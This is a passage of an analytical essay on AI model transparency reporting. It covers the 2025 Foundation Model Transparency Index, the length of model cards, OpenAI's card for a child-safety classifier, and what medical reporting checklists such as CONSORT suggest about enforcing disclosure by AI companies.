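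However, the 2025 index measured different things in different companies. Four of the 13 companies were new, and five from the year before had gone. The individual scores allow a rough calculation of how much this mattered. (The paper gives two scores for a few companies, and the ones used here reproduce its average of 40.69.)

| Source of the fall | Points |
|---|---|
| Five companies left, and they had scored above the average | 2.7 |
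| The nine companies in both editions fell from 55.3 to 49.2 | 6.1 |
| Four companies joined, with an average of 21.5 | 8.5 |
| **Total** | **17.3** |

Nearly two-thirds of the fall therefore came from the change in which companies were included. Among the nine that stayed, Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37. The average for the other seven rose slightly, from 54.7 to 56.3, because large gains by IBM and the enterprise AI company Writer outweighed the losses at the rest.

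The indicators had changed too. Of the 100, 55 were new, 36 were altered and only nine were the same. Many were stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Anthropic and Mistral had also stopped submitting their own reports, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves. Companies that submitted reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't, partly because they used the reports to publish new information.

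Some of the decline is real. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta disclosed how many chips it had used for its earlier model but gave only the type for Llama 4, for which it published no technical report. Wan and colleagues give such examples but no average for the nine unchanged indicators, so the size of the real decline is unknown, though it is probably much smaller than 17 points.

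The results on safety evidence don't depend on any comparison with 2024. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

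The index measures whether a company disclosed something, not the quality of the test behind it. It also isn't fully independent of the STREAM audit. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, co-wrote STREAM and helped write the EU's Code of Practice, so the index, STREAM and the Code partly reflect the same view of what companies should disclose.

### Long reports and missing ones

Model reports have become very long. In September 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released models within about a week, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) tried to reduce the evidence on each model to the size of a Pokémon card. It covered 22 model and system cards, totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading at 240 words a minute. Anthropic's were the longest on average.

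The models remained hard to compare after more reading. Some model cards had dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Companies often chose different tests, and even on the same test they might have used different subsets of the questions or let the model reason for longer. Several shared benchmarks had also become too easy to show differences between the leading models. Campsie and colleagues point out that a company often has a good reason to design its own test, because the existing ones no longer measure what it is worried about. Even so, a reader comparing two long cards finds few results that appear in both.

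Length is a poor measure of completeness because the most useful details are short. An expert would learn more from the eight words "150 questions, one attempt each, refusal training off" than from a page about the company's commitment to rigorous testing. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers had become longer, in part because companies now explained why they weren't answering. Anthropic gave the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it didn't disclose information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Saying that information is being withheld is better than omitting it without comment, but it shouldn't count as disclosure.

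A template doesn't guarantee content either. *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like* cites a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. The sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were among those most often left empty. Anyone can post a model there, so the study is weak evidence about the largest companies. It does show that people filled in the easy parts when the model card was a convention that nobody enforced.

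Some reports are missing or come too late. If a company publishes its risk results weeks after releasing a model, customers have already had to decide whether to use it, and a critic who finds a serious gap can no longer affect the release. The index found that nine of the 13 companies had no pre-release risk results available on release day. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6 as the first of xAI's models with extensive documentation, although xAI had also published a card for Grok 4.20. The STREAM audit probably gives too favourable a picture of the industry, partly because a ranking of reports by quality leaves out companies that have no report.

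### A card that outsiders could use

In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Platforms can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but they need a classifier to find new ones. They have relied on very few classifiers, and the companies that make them publish almost nothing about how well these classifiers work.

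*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that platforms can use the published figures to decide how suspicious an image must look before the system flags it, and when to have a person check. Developers can use them to see which weaknesses to fix first. The most important figure, and the least flattering, is that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

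An overall detection rate would have hidden this gap. Because OpenAI published the gap, a child-protection organisation can send more images to human reviewers, and OpenAI will face questions if the next version is no better. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that rival classifiers have similar gaps, but nobody outside those companies can check.

One of the five experts, Margaret Mitchell, led the original paper on model cards, so the group was likely to welcome a good one. They also assessed the card, not the classifier, and it is too early to know whether platforms will use the figures as the experts hope. The original format also suits this classifier unusually well, because it has one job and plainly fails when it misses an image. Still, the card's evidence about the safeguard is specific enough to act on, and OpenAI was able to publish it without releasing any of the images.

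### What happened in medicine

AI reporting standards are too new for anyone to know whether they work, but medical ones have a much longer record. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, first appeared in 1996, and by 2012 more than 600 journals had endorsed it.

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in journals that didn't on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. The table shows four of those five, followed by two items that did not improve. A ratio of 1.81 means that if 20% of trials in other journals reported an item properly, about 36% did in endorsing journals.

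| What the trial report should describe | Ratio, endorsing to other journals (99% interval) |
|---|---|
| How staff were kept from knowing the next patient's treatment in advance | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) |
| How the researchers chose the sample size | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) |
| How they generated the random order | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) |
| The scientific background | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) |
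| Who could take part | 0.95 (0.56 to 1.62) |

The fifth was the total score, which was 0.68 standard deviations higher in endorsing journals. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trial in an endorsing journal was more completely reported than about three-quarters of trials elsewhere. The largest gains were on technical items that researchers easily forget, while almost everyone already described the background.

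These comparisons can't prove that CONSORT caused the difference, because none of the evaluations was an experiment. Journals that endorse a checklist may also have stricter editors or attract more careful researchers. Three of the reviewers also led the development of CONSORT. But a journal could count as "endorsing" CONSORT with just a sentence in its instructions to authors, so the comparison may understate the effect of a properly enforced checklist.

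Reporting has also improved over time. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used a language model to check 21,041 trial reports for CONSORT items. The reports contained 27% of the items in the period up to 1990, 34% in the 1990s and 57% after 2010. Human reviewers judged 81% of a sample of the model's decisions correct and another 10% partly correct. A smaller study, cited in *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, found a similar change in the abstracts of surgical trials, from 6.1 of 15 items before CONSORT to 8.1 after it. Journal policies and the public registration of trials also changed over those decades, so CONSORT may not explain all of the improvement. The level is still low for a standard that is nearly 30 years old. Across the whole period, only 16% of reports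 described how researchers concealed which treatment the next patient would get. Staff who know this can steer healthier patients towards one group.

### Asking for a checklist or checking it

Two randomised experiments give a better idea of what makes a checklist work. The first, *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), tested ARRIVE, a similar checklist for animal research. It randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE into two groups. For one group, the journal asked authors to complete the checklist and give the page where each item appeared, but nobody checked their answers against the manuscripts.

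The request improved reporting on only one of 38 items, the description of the animals' housing and care. The share of papers meeting that item rose from 52% to 74%. No paper in either group met the full standard.

In the second experiment, reported in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a CONSORT specialist checked eight core items in trial manuscripts at *BMJ Open* and sent the authors specific requests, such as to name exactly who knew which treatment each patient was getting. After revision, the manuscripts in this group reported an average of 7.0 items properly, compared with 5.7 in the control group. The adjusted difference was 1.43 items (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58). The intervention took 87 minutes per manuscript.

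That trial had only 24 manuscripts, all from one journal, and six of them never reached the revision stage, so the researchers had to estimate their scores. The true effect could be quite small. But the result fits what Hair and colleagues report about ten Nature journals, where reporting improved compared with other journals after editors made a checklist compulsory at the first revision.

### From medical journals to AI companies

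Publishing STREAM, or even persuading every AI company to endorse it, is therefore unlikely to be enough to make reports complete. Somebody also has to check each report against STREAM's criteria and ask for what is missing. This would take little work compared with releasing a model. At the specialist's pace of 87 minutes for eight items, checking 23 criteria would take a little over four hours per test, or about a working week for ten tests. Only a small number of companies release the most capable models, so a few specialists could check all their reports.

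The Transparency Index offers some evidence that companies disclose more when asked. In 2024, the index asked companies to submit reports for the first time, and they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, companies' scores rose by nearly ten points on average after the researchers sent them their initial results and discussed them. These were not randomised experiments, and the change of method makes 2023 and 2024 hard to compare, but companies did disclose new information, including measures to prevent the theft of model weights, a subject on which many had previously published nothing.

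Unlike the index, a medical editor can refuse a paper until its authors add the missing item, because researchers need the journal. AI companies publish model reports on their own websites, so only a regulator or an important customer could impose a similar condition on them. The lesson from medicine therefore applies most directly to academic papers about AI. *Frontier Lag (2026)* proposes that journals reject papers without review unless they state which model version was tested, how it compared with the strongest models, and, where relevant, whether it was using a reasoning mode. The paper includes a plan to repeat its audit of the literature in 2028 to see whether practice has changed.

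The reasons for omissions also differ. A researcher who leaves out the method of randomisation has usually forgotten it or not understood the question, and a polite request fixes that. An AI company may leave out its elicitation methods or a bad result on purpose. A request would probably still help with accidental gaps, such as an unreported number of questions, but would do little about deliberate ones. Most of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found may be accidental.

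Legal requirements alone may not make published records more complete either. Srinivasan and colleagues found that trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration reported slightly fewer items in their published articles than other trials, 61% against 67%. The researchers consider the difference too small to matter in practice and suspect that the same people have to divide their time between regulatory filings and journal articles. AI developers could face the same problem if they put their best documentation into confidential filings.

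CONSORT also had a stable subject, since random assignment works the same way now as it did in 1996. A benchmark for AI models can become too easy within a year, so an AI checklist can't be tied to particular tests. The medical studies measured how many checklist items were reported, and none shows that better reports led to better trials.

### Writing to the checklist

A checklist can also give false reassurance. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, compared 12 published trials with the checklists their authors had submitted. Six had used the wrong version of the checklist. Of the other six, only one paper contained everything its authors had ticked. In one case the authors claimed to have described how they concealed the order of treatments, but the paper mentioned only that someone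 had picked a card "blindly". Twelve trials are too few for a reliable rate, but all were published in journals that require the checklist. The editors may have assumed that if the checklist was completed, the paper reported everything it should.

AI developers could make the same mistake with the completeness score from *Evaluation Cards*, which the project offers as a check before release. A developer that wrote "standard prompts" under elicitation would raise its score without telling readers how it prompted the model. STREAM's more specific questions make such vague answers harder to give.

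A checklist that asks for the right facts can lead a company to publish them even if the company cares only about its score. IBM scored 95 on the Transparency Index, the highest score any company has achieved. Almost all its answers copy the format of the index's examples, but they also contain real information, such as an estimate that one of its models cost $10 million to build.

### Testing less to disclose less

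The more serious danger is that a company runs fewer tests so that it has less to report. OpenAI could have avoided criticism of its classifier by never breaking the results down by race. Wan and colleagues note that publishing evidence of risk may expose a company to lawsuits, while a high score on an ability test helps sell the product. The state laws add to this incentive because they require large developers to summarise the assessments they carry out but mostly let them choose the tests.

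Scoring reports by average completeness per test can favor a developer that reports fewer tests. In an invented example, Model A's developer runs 12 tests and reports 12 of 23 details for each, while a competitor runs two tests and reports 20 of 23 for each. The competitor scores higher, 87% to 52%, even though its report gives readers only 40 details about two possible dangers, compared with 144 details about 12 in the first report. The index handles this better because a company that publishes no risk tests gets no point for them.

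There is no direct evidence that any AI company has dropped a test to avoid publishing the result, and such evidence would be hard to find. A company may have a good reason to stop running a test, as Anthropic did with research tasks that had become too easy for its models. Outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart unless the company lists the tests it has dropped and explains why.

There are signs that companies avoid demanding requests for information. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, when the criteria became stricter. But Stanford CRFM also contacted more companies in 2025, and those that declined gave other reasons. One said its team was too busy. Another said such transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, though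 the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses.
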